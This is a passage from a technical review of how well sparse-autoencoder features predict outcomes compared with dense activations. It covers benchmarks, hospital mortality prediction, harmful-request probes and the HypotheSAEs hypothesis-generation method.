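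Part of the SAE features' apparent advantage therefore came from comparing SAE probes that used the whole text with a dense baseline that used only the last token. Gallifant and colleagues, who found that SAE features did better on safety-related datasets, also used a last-token dense baseline. Their study differed in other ways, because they converted each feature to a yes-or-no value and gave the probe every feature. Kantamneni and colleagues found that yes-or-no values made their own pooled SAE probes worse.

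*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, warns against attributing the whole disagreement to pooling. The two studies used different features, classifiers and baselines, so their results can differ without contradicting each other.

### Finding a concept with one feature

Analysts usually explain a prediction by naming one feature at a time, so it matters how well a single feature detects the concept in its description. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested this on two layers each of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. It took 500 concepts per test from the published descriptions of SAE features and used a language model to write texts expressing each concept.

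The test also included hard negatives, which use a related word in a different sense. For example, a detector for rivers shouldn't fire on "bank" when it means a lender. Every method scored each token and used the highest token score as the score for the whole text.

The supervised methods learned from 144 labelled examples per concept. The simplest, difference-in-means, subtracts the average activation of the negative examples from that of the positive ones and scores a new token by how far its activation extends in the resulting direction. Difference-in-means was among the best methods, and SAEs were not competitive.

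Difference-in-means uses nearly the same statistic that Kantamneni and colleagues used to choose SAE features. They computed the difference between class averages for each feature and kept the features with the largest differences. Difference-in-means instead uses the entire difference between class averages as a new direction, which can point anywhere in activation space, even where the SAE has no feature.

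The concepts in AxBench came from the SAEs' own features, which could favor the SAEs, but the descriptions of those features may be wrong. For example, Kantamneni and colleagues found that a feature described as names of researchers and scientific authors detected Italian places and works with an AUC of 0.989. An SAE can fail in AxBench because it has no good feature for the concept or because someone described a good feature badly, and only the first would be a loss of predictive information.

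Peng and colleagues argue that known concepts are the wrong test for SAEs, because the strength of SAEs is finding unknown ones. Predicting hospital deaths avoids part of this objection, because nobody has to decide in advance which concepts matter.

### Predicting deaths from hospital records

*Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath, 2026) studies FlatASCEND, a network with 14.5 million parameters that reads a patient's record as a sequence of coded events, such as a high troponin result or a dose of warfarin. It learns to predict the next event and when it will happen. Each of its activations has 384 numbers, and the SAEs trained on them have 3,072 features, 16 of which are active for each event.

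The researchers averaged each feature over all the events in a patient's record and fitted a logistic regression to these averages to predict death. They did the same with the activations. A third probe used no network, only counts of each kind of event.

The records come from three public collections. MIMIC-IV covers intensive care at one hospital, eICU covers intensive care at 208 hospitals, and INSPECT covers outpatients. The table gives the AUC for predicting death. For early records, the probes used only the first 48 hours in intensive care. For INSPECT, they used one year of the record to predict death over three years.

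| Records | SAE features | Dense activations | Event counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV, first 48 hours | 0.836 | 0.914 | 0.864 |
| eICU, first 48 hours | 0.871 | 0.880 | 0.827 |
| INSPECT, first year | 0.697 | 0.800 | 0.785 |
| MIMIC-IV, full record | 0.997 | 0.975 | 0.945 |
| eICU, full record | 0.998 | 0.967 | 0.855 |
| INSPECT, full record | 0.929 | 0.811 | 0.767 |

On early MIMIC-IV records, the SAE probe ranks the wrong patient higher in 16.4% of pairs, compared with 8.6% for the dense probe. It also does worse than counting events, so it lost information that was available without any network. On eICU the gap is only 0.009, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap almost completely (0.843 to 0.903 for the SAE probe, 0.857 to 0.903 for the dense probe). The INSPECT gap is large but is based on 41 deaths.

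The researchers trained a separate SAE on each collection's own activations, so unfamiliar data can't explain these losses. The features didn't look like noise either. In a middle layer of the INSPECT model, 92% of them had more than half of their activity in one clinical category, such as lab results or medications, so features can be easy to categorise and still miss much of what predicts death.

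### Why full records favour the SAE

With full records, the SAE probe beats the dense probe in all three collections, but these results don't measure prediction in any useful sense. The full record of a patient who died includes the events just before death, such as a comfort-care order, the withdrawal of treatment or the last lab results, so a probe can score well by detecting that a patient is already dying.

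There may be an even more direct leak, because FlatASCEND's vocabulary includes a code for death. Sainsbury and colleagues removed this code from the event counts, but they don't describe doing the same for the SAE features or the activations. If the code stayed in the full records, one feature that fires on it could explain AUCs of 0.997 and 0.998.

Sainsbury and colleagues suggest that the leak helps SAE features more than activations because TopK keeps the large values produced by distinct events and drops the small ones spread over many directions. Averaging probably adds to this effect.

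Suppose a record has 200 events, and a comfort-care order at one of them adds 8 to the activation along some direction. Ordinary variation along this direction has a standard deviation of 1 at every event. After averaging over the events, the order contributes 8/200 = 0.04, while the ordinary variation has a standard deviation of 1/√200 ≈ 0.07. Ranking patients by this average gives an AUC of only about 0.66.

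Suppose an SAE feature fires only when the value along this direction is above 5. Ordinary events almost never reach that value, so the feature's average is above zero almost only for patients with the order, and its AUC is close to 1. The information in the feature was already in the activations before averaging. A dense probe that scored each event before combining the scores could use the same threshold.

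Averaging may have reduced the dense probe's performance on early records too. On INSPECT, a prediction head that learned which events to attend to reached an AUC of 0.868, compared with 0.800 for the averaged activations. The head used a different split of the patients, with 79 deaths, so the two AUCs aren't strictly comparable.

### Length of stay

Among the three public collections, the largest loss is for length of stay on INSPECT, where R² (the share of the variance that the predictions explain) was 0.133 for SAE features and 0.673 for dense activations. This comparison also used full records, so it isn't a forecast either. The gap was only about 0.025 on both intensive-care collections but 0.908 on a private collection of diabetes records, so the INSPECT result is a poor guide to the typical loss.

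Sainsbury and colleagues then tested whether sparsity caused the gap by allowing more active features, which should have narrowed it if so. Instead, R² fell from 0.133 with 16 active features to 0.069 with 64 and −0.152 with 128. The AUC for death, also on full records, rose from 0.929 to 0.960 over the same range. They conclude that sparse features suit discrete events but lose continuous quantities.

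The R² of −0.152 means the predictions were worse than giving every patient the average length of stay. Lost information can't account for a score that low, because even a code with no information would allow an R² of about zero. The regression was probably overfitting, which may also explain some of the gap at 16 active features.

### Features that don't come back

Sainsbury and colleagues trained the INSPECT SAE three times from different random starting points. In the middle layer, which they used for prediction, only 21% of features had a close match in the other runs (a decoder direction with cosine similarity above 0.7). The figure was 42% at the input layer, where many features stand for a single event code, and 20% at the last layer.

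The other 79% may still contain information about the outcome, because different dictionaries can hold the same information in different features. The overall results seemed stable across the runs that the researchers examined, although they didn't measure how much the AUC varied. But the differences between dictionaries are a problem for anyone who explains a prediction by naming a feature. For example, the strongest single predictor of death in MIMIC-IV was a feature for high troponin (a sign of heart damage) together with a high white cell count, and an SAE trained again on the same records might not have that feature.

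The researchers also tested whether some features affect what FlatASCEND generates. Warfarin, a blood thinner, raises a clotting measure called INR, and the network's simulated records reproduce this. The researchers removed or weakened features for high INR and measured how the simulated effect of warfarin changed. In three of four versions of the test, the change was 1.8 to 3.1 times as large as the average for random sets of features, but it never fell outside the range of the random sets. The test therefore doesn't establish that these features affect the network's output more than others do.

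### How well do random features do?

An SAE probe benefits from both the dictionary and the labels used to pick features from it. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much the dictionary contributes. They trained ordinary SAEs with 73,728 features on Gemma-2-2B, along with three versions whose training was restricted. One kept its random initial decoder directions, another kept its random initial encoder weights, and the third had to keep each decoder direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting value.

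Each concept's classifier used only the single best feature, chosen using labels. The headline accuracy was 0.72 for ordinary SAEs and 0.69 for the partly random ones, compared with 0.50 for guessing. At one sparsity setting, accuracy was 0.70 for both the ordinary SAE and the version with random decoder directions, and 0.65 for the version with random encoder weights.

Korznikov and colleagues point out that with tens of thousands of features, some will track a concept by chance. An accuracy of 0.70 from one feature is therefore weak evidence that SAE training found the concept. On a test of whether a language model could describe their features, the partly random SAEs scored almost as well as fully trained ones (0.87 compared with 0.90).

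These baselines are not entirely random, though, because some part of the SAE learned from the activations in every version. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting value has 36% of its squared length orthogonal to that value, which is enough to learn quite a lot. Also, the best single feature of a fully trained SAE reaches only 0.72, so there isn't much room for a worse dictionary to score lower.

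The researchers also ran a synthetic test in which they knew the true properties. They put 3,200 properties into 100 dimensions, with 20 present on average, and gave four types of SAE the correct number of features and the correct sparsity. When some properties were much more common than others, as in real models, all four SAEs explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the properties and the TopK SAE recovered 43%. The recovered properties were mostly those that appeared most often.

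When all properties were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9%, so the uneven frequencies caused most of its failure. We'd expect this from the earlier formula, in which a feature reduces the loss in proportion to how often its property occurs. The other three recovered almost nothing even with equal frequencies, although they still explained about 67% of the variance. These experiments had no outcome to predict, so they show which properties go missing but not how much an AUC would fall.

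### Replications on other models and SAEs

Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their main tests on Llama-3.1-8B, using TopK SAEs from another group, and again found that SAE probes gave no benefit on average. They also compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024 on Gemma-2-2B. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend wasn't statistically significant. A Google DeepMind team also reported that SAE probes did worse than dense probes. In the FailSAE experiments, however, SAE features beat raw embeddings.

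*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) is a useful replication because it gave the probe each method's code without using labels to pick a few features. On eight text-classification datasets with Gemma-2-2B, average accuracy was 94.63% for a TopK SAE and 95.62% for the original activations. On Pythia-70M, a much smaller model, both scored 92.21%.

In the language models that researchers have tested, a probe on the full code loses very little predictive information, at least on ordinary test data. A probe limited to one feature loses much more. These models all date from 2024 or earlier, so the results may not hold for newer ones.

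### Is the lack of labels to blame?

Barin-Pacela and colleagues have evidence that training without labels does not explain all of these gaps. They also tested an older method of learning a dictionary, which, like an SAE, rebuilds activations from few features and uses no labels. Instead of an encoder, it uses an algorithm called FISTA, which searches for a good sparse code for each activation by improving the code step by step.

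On Gemma-2-2B, this method reached 95.79%, slightly above the dense probe and 1.16 percentage points above the SAE, and it beat the SAE on all eight datasets. A dictionary trained without labels can therefore do about as well as the activations on these tasks, so the SAE's lower score must come at least partly from how it learns its dictionary or computes its codes.

To test whether the encoder or the dictionary was the main problem, the researchers used synthetic data and replaced the SAE's encoder with the step-by-step search, while keeping its dictionary. This barely helped. With the correct dictionary, the same search recovered the properties almost perfectly, so the dictionary was the main problem. They also show that labels don't automatically fix the problem. In a small example with three properties in two dimensions, even SAEs trained with full supervision fail on a combination of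 properties that was missing from the training data.

Kantamneni and colleagues found that probe scores rose on almost every dataset as they kept more features, so some of the loss comes from keeping only a few. SAEs with more active features per token also gave better probes, which suggests that sparsity contributes to the loss. The width of the dictionary hardly mattered. None of these comparisons measures how much better an SAE would have done if its dictionary had been trained using labels.

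### An experiment that would separate the causes

A good experiment would fit the same kind of probe at several points between the activation and the chosen features. We can see what each point measures by splitting the score of a dense linear probe. If the probe has weights w, its score for an activation x, apart from the probe's own constant, is

$$w \cdot x = w \cdot c + \sum_i z_i\,(w \cdot d_i) + w \cdot (x - \hat{x})$$

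The first two terms are the score the probe would give the SAE's reconstruction. The last term is the reconstruction error's contribution to the score. If the probe ranks patients just as well without that term, the SAE kept what the probe uses, even if the error is large in other directions.

By the same equation, any linear probe on the reconstruction is also a linear probe on the code, with weight w · d_i on feature i. With enough training data, a probe on the full code should therefore do at least as well as one on the reconstruction. If it does worse, as may have happened with length of stay, the cause is overfitting in the probe rather than the SAE.

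The researchers would fit probes to the activation, the reconstruction, the full code and a few selected features. A drop in performance from the activation to the reconstruction would measure what the SAE discarded, at least for linear probes. A drop from the full code to the selected features would measure what was lost by keeping only a few. Every probe would need the same pooling options, including one that learns which tokens to attend to.

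*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses several of these controls. It varies the number of features (1, 20 or 100), compares averages over tokens with the final token, and trains SAEs from five random seeds. Its baselines include the full activation and 20 randomly chosen features. It also repeats the feature selection inside each round of cross-validation, so that it doesn't choose the probe's features using the same examples it uses to tune the probe.

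To measure the effect of missing labels, we would need to train pairs of SAEs with the same starting weights, data, width and number of active features. Both SAEs in a pair would have a loss term for the outcome, but one would get the real labels and the other the same labels shuffled among the training examples. Since both have the extra term, the difference between their probe scores on new patients would come from the labels alone.

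Repeating this at several levels of sparsity would be important because the effect of missing labels depends on the sparsity level. In the earlier example with a formatting property and an outcome property, the SAE dropped the outcome because it had room for only one feature. Labels could have made it keep the outcome instead, and room for a second feature could have let it keep both. If the gap between real and shuffled labels shrinks as more features are allowed to be active, labels help mainly by determining what a limited code includes. If the gap stays, the SAE is failing to learn the outcome's direction even when it has room for it.

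## Does training the autoencoder on data from the task help?

Researchers can train the SAE on activations from the task's own inputs without changing its loss. If the task is to predict death from patient records, they would use those records instead of general web text. The SAE then has to reconstruct whatever varies in the activations from those records. That may include information that predicts death, but the loss still doesn't reward that prediction.

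### What task data changes in the loss

In the earlier formula, the amount a feature reduces the loss is proportional to p, the share of inputs in which its property occurs. That formula assumed the SAE's constants were zero. We need to drop this assumption for narrow data, because a property can become so common that a learned constant reconstructs most of it.

Take a property of strength m, and suppose λ is close to zero. Without a feature for the property, the SAE does best by adding its average, pm, to every reconstruction. Inputs with the property are then off by (1 − p)m and the others by pm, so the average squared error is

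$$p\,(1-p)^2 m^2 + (1-p)\,p^2 m^2 = p\,(1-p)\,m^2$$

A feature for the property removes this error, so the autoencoder gains more from the feature when the error is larger. Suppose a symptom appears in 1 in 10,000 general texts but in 10% of one hospital ward's records. When the autoencoder is trained on the ward's records, the symptom's feature removes about 900 times as much error (0.09m² compared with 0.0001m²). A feature for something that all the records share, such as being in medical English, now removes no error, which leaves more of the dictionary for other properties.

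With task data, a feature's worth still depends only on the frequency and strength of the property it represents. A line that a template adds to half of the records has the highest possible value of p(1 − p), whether or not it is related to survival. Under an L1 penalty, a feature for a property weaker than λ/2 is still worth nothing, however common the property becomes.

Labels influence the SAE if researchers use them to choose the training data. Suppose 1% of patients die, and the researchers sample records so that deaths make up half of the training set. If a property occurs in the records of all patients who die and no others, its worth rises from 0.0099m² to 0.25m². Anything else that is more common in those records, including accidental patterns, also becomes more frequent. Shuffling the labels before sampling would produce a different SAE, so this SAE is conditioned on the outcome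 even though its loss doesn't use the labels.

### A dictionary for medical text

O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained SAEs on about 195,000 medical questions and answers, mostly from entrance exams. They used activations from layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and compared their SAEs with Gemma Scope, a public collection that Google DeepMind trained on broad text.

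The medical SAEs explained about 15–20% more of the variance at every level of sparsity. Replacing Gemma's activations with the SAEs' reconstructions also degraded its next-token predictions less.

Many of the features were more specific to medicine than Gemma Scope's. The published examples include features for taste sensations, infectious mononucleosis and injuries to the femur, while the Gemma Scope examples include features for the word "often", forms of "get", and the articles "a" and "an". The medical features also scored better on automated tests of their descriptions, although the two SAEs compared had different widths (about 65,000 and 32,000 features).

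O'Neill and colleagues then measured how much of the reconstruction error a linear regression could predict from the activation, as Engels and colleagues had done for general SAEs. The medical SAEs' errors were less predictable, which suggests that these SAEs missed fewer directions. This result is harder to interpret than the others because predictability partly reflects how little an SAE has reconstructed. For example, an SAE that always output zero would have an error equal to the activation, which a linear regression can predict perfectly. The share of variance that neither the SAE nor the regression could explain was higher for the medical SAEs.

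None of these tests involves predicting an outcome. The training text also includes the correct answers to the exam questions, so anyone predicting those answers from these features would have to use only the tokens before the answer.

The hospital SAEs in the previous section are a better test because their features were used to predict deaths. They were also trained on the task's own records, but on early MIMIC-IV records the SAE probe still did clearly worse than the dense probe. Sainsbury and colleagues didn't train a general SAE for comparison, so we can't tell how much the hospital data helped.

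### Detecting harmful requests

The Google DeepMind study from the previous section did compare SAEs trained on different data. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful intent, where a user asks a chat model for something harmful. The label depends only on the request, not on whether the model refuses. They used activations from layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B.

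The probes had 4,046 training examples and 1,014 validation examples. An out-of-distribution set had another 3,850 examples from other datasets. It included harmful requests that looked harmless and harmless ones that looked harmful, altered in ways the probes hadn't seen in training. The researchers expected SAE probes to have an advantage on this set, because a probe that uses only a few concepts should have less room to learn accidental patterns.

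The dense probe had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation sets and 0.999 out of distribution. The best single SAE feature couldn't fit the training set. A probe on about 20 features fit the training set and did well on new examples from the same distribution, but it was clearly worse out of distribution.

The researchers suspected that the SAEs performed worse than the dense probe because of their training data. The original SAEs were trained on the chat model's activations on general text formatted as user messages, which included none of the model's own replies. The researchers therefore trained new SAEs on real chat data and also fine-tuned the old ones on it. Both approaches helped about equally, and fine-tuning closed roughly half of the gap to the dense probe.

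Smith and colleagues then added the probe's own training prompts to the SAE's fine-tuning data, varying how many times they repeated the prompts. This made no significant difference. They warn that their setup may be too noisy to show small effects, but a large benefit from training on the exact task inputs should have been visible.

Probes on the SAE's full reconstruction help explain the remaining gap. On test examples from the original distribution, such a probe performed only 0.002 worse than a probe on the original activations. Out of distribution, it was 0.048 worse with the original SAE and 0.039 worse after chat fine-tuning. Fine-tuning removed less than a fifth of this loss, though it closed about half the gap for probes on a few features. It seems to have helped mainly by giving the SAE features that match harmful intent more closely, and much less by preserving information that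 the original reconstruction lost.

Smith and colleagues offer several explanations for the failure. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, even in a perfect dictionary. The SAE may have learned the right concepts badly or missed some of them. Or it may represent accidental patterns just as well as real signs of harm, in which case nothing steers a sparse probe toward the real ones. The last explanation follows directly from the loss, which rewards both kinds of pattern for helping to reconstruct the activations.

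The dense probe also benefited somewhat from the SAE. While inspecting SAE features, the researchers noticed that one of the best at separating the two classes responded to question marks. It separated them because only the harmless examples contained questions. The researchers removed this and other formatting differences before training the final probes. Otherwise, the dense probe would probably have learned the formatting too and generalized worse.

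### Is this a test of SAEs or of sparse classifiers?

Interpretability researcher Sam Marks argued that the study tests whether classifiers generalize better when they depend on a few reasonable concepts, which isn't a question about SAEs or even about neural networks. He objected that it doesn't test whether SAEs represent concepts cleanly or completely. Even if an SAE split activations perfectly into understandable concepts, he argued, a probe on a few of them might not generalize better than a dense probe.

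One of the study's authors replied that the size of the gap still counts against SAEs. In the author's view, slightly worse performance would have been acceptable, but a large gap implies that the SAE failed to find the right concepts, either because harmful intent isn't a real concept in the model or because the SAE is bad. The author also said that the team lost confidence in SAEs because of many results, including failures on other tasks, not just this experiment.

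Marks is right about the probes on a few features, since we don't know how well they would do with a perfect SAE. But his objection doesn't apply to the probe on the full reconstruction, which isn't restricted to a few concepts. That probe would lose nothing with a perfect SAE, but it lost 0.048 and 0.039 with these, so the SAEs themselves cause at least part of the problem.

Another commenter suggested that the SAE might have a feature for the model's own version of harmful intent, which could differ slightly from the version in the labels. A probe on that feature would get some labels wrong even though the feature described the model correctly. The commenter proposed replacing the human-defined outcome with the model's own behaviour, by predicting whether the model will refuse a request.

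### SAEs for a single sentence pattern

Training data can be much narrower than chat or medicine. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) trained SAEs on GPT-2 Small's activations for sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", where the correct next word is "Mary". Researchers had already identified which parts of the model solve this task and found that they rely on three attributes: the answer name (Mary), the repeated name (John), and which of the two comes first.

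Knowing the attributes let Makelov and colleagues build a supervised dictionary to compare with the SAEs. The direction for Mary as the answer is

$$u_{\text{Mary}} = \text{mean of } x \text{ when the answer is Mary} \;-\; \text{mean of all } x$$

They built a direction for every other name and for each order in the same way. An activation is approximately the overall mean plus three directions, one for each attribute. To change the answer from Mary to Mike, they subtracted Mary's direction and added Mike's. They compared the network's next prediction after this edit with its prediction after swapping in the real activation from a sentence about Mike. The two predictions agreed more than 80% of the time, though for the repeated name, leaving the activation unedited often gave a similar result.

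For each sentence, they searched separately for the SAE features whose removal or addition would bring the activation closest to the real one, so an SAE could succeed without having one fixed feature for Mary. With SAEs trained on the task, editing up to six features could change the order attribute and, to a small extent, the answer name. With SAEs trained on general web text, it often took 32 or more.

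Makelov and colleagues also trained task SAEs with the decoder directions kept fixed at their random starting values. These did about as well as the web-text SAEs and much worse than ordinary task SAEs. Directions learned from web text were therefore no more useful for controlling this task than random directions paired with an encoder trained on the task.

### Two failures that task data did not fix

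Both failures appeared at a point in the network that helps determine which name it copies. The activation there contains the answer name and the repeated name, and removing either one affects the output by about the same amount. But the task SAEs learned features for many individual answer names and few repeated names, across a wide range of dictionary sizes and sparsity penalties. Makelov and colleagues call this occlusion.

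The supervised directions for the answer names were slightly longer than those for the repeated names. The more the answer names were artificially weakened in the activations, the more features the SAEs learned for the repeated names. A toy model with directions of similar lengths showed the same pattern.

Our formula for a feature's worth suggests why a small difference in strength could matter so much. Suppose λ/2 is 0.8 and two equally common properties have strengths of 1.0 and 0.9. Their features are worth 0.04p and 0.01p, so a 10% difference in strength becomes a fourfold difference in worth. The formula doesn't include how much the network's output depends on each property.

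The other failure is over-splitting. The order of the names has only two values, but the SAEs divided it among ten or more features. Each feature fired on a small group of sentences with the same order, and the groups barely overlapped and had no clear meaning. SAEs trained from other random starting points or on other samples of sentences learned order features that were more similar than expected by chance, so overfitting doesn't fully explain the splitting.

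In a toy model, over-splitting lowers the loss. Makelov and colleagues generated activations from two equally likely clusters with random variation around each centre. An SAE with one feature per cluster would be the natural description, but an SAE with many suitably chosen random features has a lower total loss because it can also reconstruct some of the variation within each cluster. This holds for any L1 penalty, even with unlimited data. They note that over-splitting may not be a flaw, since a two-valued attribute may not be the best sparse description of the network's activations. It is still a problem for someone who wants one feature that tracks the order.

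### Better SAEs on the same task

Makelov and colleagues hadn't tuned these SAEs carefully. In a follow-up, *SAEs Discover Meaningful Features in the IOI Task* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024), they used better training methods and newer designs, including TopK SAEs and gated SAEs, the latter of which compute whether a feature fires separately from how strongly it fires. The best SAEs came close to the supervised dictionary at changing the answer name and the order, even when each edit could exchange only two features. TopK SAEs did well with just three active features, the number expected from the three known attributes.

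This is the best result for training on task data in these studies, but the researchers also used the task to choose the SAE. For gated and ordinary SAEs, they trained several versions and kept the one whose edits came closest to the real activations. The edits could still use different features for different sentences, and they worked less well when the researchers chose features by how reliably each one indicated a particular name or order.

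The follow-up also left out edits to the repeated name, because making no edit scored almost as well as the supervised edit. It therefore didn't test whether the better SAEs avoid occlusion. The SAEs' order features were not very similar to the supervised ones, which the researchers suspect is due to splitting. In the later conference version of the original paper, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) describe gated and TopK SAEs as competitive with supervised features, but still report both occlusion and splitting.

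### When the network has learned from the labels

The experiments on harmful requests and sentence completion kept the networks fixed. If someone first fine-tunes a network on the outcome labels, an SAE trained on its activations can depend on the labels indirectly. Fine-tuning may strengthen the direction that separates the classes, because the network's final layers use it to predict the labels. With λ = 0.5, a feature for a property of strength 0.2 doesn't reduce the SAE's training loss, but if fine-tuning raises the strength to 1, the feature reduces the loss by about 0.56p.

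Our earlier definition takes the activations as given, so it wouldn't count this SAE as conditioned on the outcome. Shuffling the labels after fine-tuning wouldn't change the SAE, but shuffling them before fine-tuning would change the network and probably the SAE too. The SAE would also inherit any shortcuts the network had learned, such as using a full stop to recognize AI-written text.

How much this matters depends on how much training with labels changes the activations. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation* (Lim, Choi and colleagues, 2024) studies this in CLIP, a network that classifies an image by finding the class description that matches it best. The adaptation method keeps CLIP's weights frozen and learns a few extra input tokens from a small number of labelled images. These tokens are added to the inputs of both the image encoder and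 the text encoder, which processes the class descriptions.

Researchers trained an SAE with 49,152 features on the original CLIP's activations for ordinary photographs, then used it to compare CLIP before and after adaptation on 11 datasets. On a flower dataset, accuracy on the classes used for training rose from 56% to 88%, but an average of only 0.01 features per class went from low to high activity. On nine of the 11 datasets, the average was below 0.3. The main exception was a set of satellite images, where an average of 4.1 features per class became highly active and accuracy rose from 43% to 73%.

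Lim and colleagues conclude that adaptation mostly connects existing concepts to the right classes. When they kept the same limited number of top features in both models, the adapted model also classified images better than the original. Much of what the model learned from the labels may therefore be in how it uses its features, for example in the adapted class descriptions, which are not part of the image activations an SAE is trained on. If so, retraining the SAE after adaptation would give nearly the same dictionary on most of these datasets.

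An SAE trained before adaptation can only show changes in features it already has. If adaptation created a new direction, part of that direction would end up in the reconstruction error, and it might not show up as a newly active feature. Lim and colleagues chose an adaptation method that left the weights unchanged, partly so that they could use the same SAE throughout. They didn't test full fine-tuning, which can change the activations much more.

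## Is it enough to select the predictive features afterwards?

An SAE trained on task data still learns many features unrelated to the outcome. The simplest remedy is post-hoc selection, which uses labels to pick the predictive ones. This works well for generating ideas about what predicts an outcome, but it is less reliable for explaining a particular prediction, because selection is limited to features the SAE has already learned.

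### How HypotheSAEs works

Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, turned post-hoc selection into a full method called HypotheSAEs. It takes a set of texts with a known outcome, such as headlines and their clicks, and produces a list of short descriptions. Each description is a hypothesis about what predicts the outcome. The method has three steps, and the researchers then test the results:

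1. Train an SAE without labels. An OpenAI embedding model turns each text into a single vector of 1,536 numbers, and a TopK SAE learns to rebuild these vectors. The SAE needs only about 1,000 features because it covers one kind of text and not all of language.
2. Select features with labels. A regression predicts the outcome from all the features, with an L1 penalty on its weights (a method called the lasso). The penalty sets most of the weights to exactly zero. The researchers adjust it until the number of remaining features equals the number of hypotheses they want, such as 20.
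3. Describe the selected features. GPT-4o reads ten texts on which a feature is strongly active and ten on which it is weakly active, and names a concept that separates them. It does this three times, and the researchers keep the description that best matches the feature on 200 sampled texts.
4. Test the descriptions on new texts. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, marks which held-out texts contain each concept, and a new regression predicts the outcome from these marks alone.

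The language model isn't given the outcome in step 3, so it can't tailor a description to fit the clicks. Step 4 doesn't use the SAE. If a feature predicts clicks but its description is wrong, the description will probably fail the test.

Movva and colleagues also prove a limit on how much predictive value a description can lose. They define the separation score S as the difference in average outcome between texts that have a property and texts that don't, ignoring its sign. For an outcome between 0 and 1,

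$$S(\text{concept}) \ge S(\text{feature}) - \frac{1 - \min(\text{precision}, \text{recall})}{\min(\Pr[\text{concept absent}],\, \Pr[\text{feature off}])}$$

Precision here is the share of texts containing the concept that also activate the feature, and recall is the share of texts activating the feature that also contain the concept. For a feature that fires on 5% of headlines and has a separation score of 0.20, precision and recall of 0.9 mean the description's score is at least 0.20 − 0.1/0.95 ≈ 0.095. If both are 0.8, the bound is below zero and guarantees nothing. The significant hypotheses for headlines had scores between 0.09 and 0.26, so a description has to be very accurate before this proof can replace the test on new texts.

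### What did it find?

The researchers compared HypotheSAEs with three other methods. BERTopic groups the embeddings into topics without labels, and the lasso then picks predictive topics. NLParam trains a small neural network to predict the outcome from the embeddings, and a language model describes that network's neurons. HypoGeniC prompts a language model with labelled examples to generate hypotheses.

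The first tests used Wikipedia articles and legislative bills that people had sorted into detailed topics. A text counted as positive if it belonged to one of the five most common topics, and each method had to identify those topics. A third test used 15 Wikipedia topics. Averaged over the three tests, the F1 score for matching the true topics was 0.57 for HypotheSAEs, 0.51 for BERTopic, 0.21 for NLParam and 0.17 for HypoGeniC. In the test with five Wikipedia topics, HypotheSAEs found two exactly and came close on the rest. For example, it proposed New York state highways when the true topic was roads in the Northeast.

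These tests favour an SAE trained without labels, because the outcome depends on the most common topics, and representing common properties reduces reconstruction error most. A test built on rare topics would be a better check of whether the dictionary misses predictors.

The other tests used real outcomes. The headlines came in pairs written for the same Upworthy article. The site showed each user one of the two at random, and the task was to predict which got the higher click rate. The other two tasks were to predict the star ratings of Yelp restaurant reviews and the party of speakers in the US Congress of 2005–07. Each method proposed 20 hypotheses per dataset. The table shows how many were significant in a joint regression on held-out texts, and how well all 20 together predicted the outcome.

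| Method | Headlines | Yelp ratings | Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 (AUC 0.69) | 15 (R² 0.76) | 15 (AUC 0.70) |
| BERTopic | 1 (AUC 0.62) | 12 (R² 0.65) | 10 (AUC 0.64) |
| NLParam | 5 (AUC 0.66) | 11 (R² 0.58) | 8 (AUC 0.65) |
| HypoGeniC | 3 (AUC 0.65) | 12 (R² 0.78) | 5 (AUC 0.68) |

HypoGeniC predicted Yelp ratings slightly better than HypotheSAEs, but its strongest hypotheses nearly restated the rating, for example that the reviewer was disappointed with the meal overall. HypotheSAEs found more specific complaints, including food poisoning and rude staff.

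Headlines that mentioned being surprised, shocked or unprepared got more clicks, with a separation score of 0.16. Headlines that asked the reader a question got fewer, with a score of 0.12 in the other direction. No single hypothesis predicted clicks well, with individual AUCs ranging from 0.51 to 0.58. Random assignment means the headlines caused the difference in clicks within a pair, but it doesn't show that surprise caused it, because two headlines usually differ in several ways.

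An earlier study of the same Congress data had listed 300 phrases that mark a speaker's party, and counts of these phrases gave an AUC of 0.61. Movva and colleagues used their method to generate 100 hypotheses, of which 33 were significant. Adding those 33 to the phrase counts raised the AUC to 0.74, and 28 of them stayed significant after controlling for the phrases. The procedure took 18 minutes and cost $1.29 on these data, compared with 15 hours and about $70 for NLParam.

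NLParam is the most relevant comparison because it uses labels to learn its features, yet it still found fewer significant hypotheses. Training set size doesn't explain this for headlines, where both methods had all the training data. But NLParam's network isn't a sparse autoencoder, and its neurons may be harder to describe. The result therefore shows that features learned without labels can beat one method that uses them, but not that adding labels to an SAE's loss would make it worse.

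### Known and unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues use these results to argue that learning a dictionary without labels can be an advantage. They distinguish between acting on a known concept and discovering an unknown one. Mentions of dogs are a known concept, so someone who wants to detect them can collect examples. But someone studying what makes people click on headlines doesn't know which concept to look for. It may be a familiar one, such as surprise, but nobody could have labelled the headlines for surprise without first suspecting that it mattered.

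This is why they don't count the poor results of SAE probes against using SAEs for discovery. An SAE produces a list of candidates that is long enough to include unexpected ones and short enough to search. The same list can also be used to study other outcomes. A dictionary trained on headlines for a study of clicks could be searched again for features that predict shares or complaints, without retraining, whereas features trained to predict clicks might leave out whatever matters only for complaints.

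Unreliable features are also less of a problem for discovery. Suppose a feature for surprise fires on only half of the surprising headlines. It would make a poor detector, but it could still give a researcher the idea that surprise matters. The researcher could then label every headline for surprise without using the feature.

Direct marking can expose a false hypothesis, but it can't identify a predictor that was never on the list.

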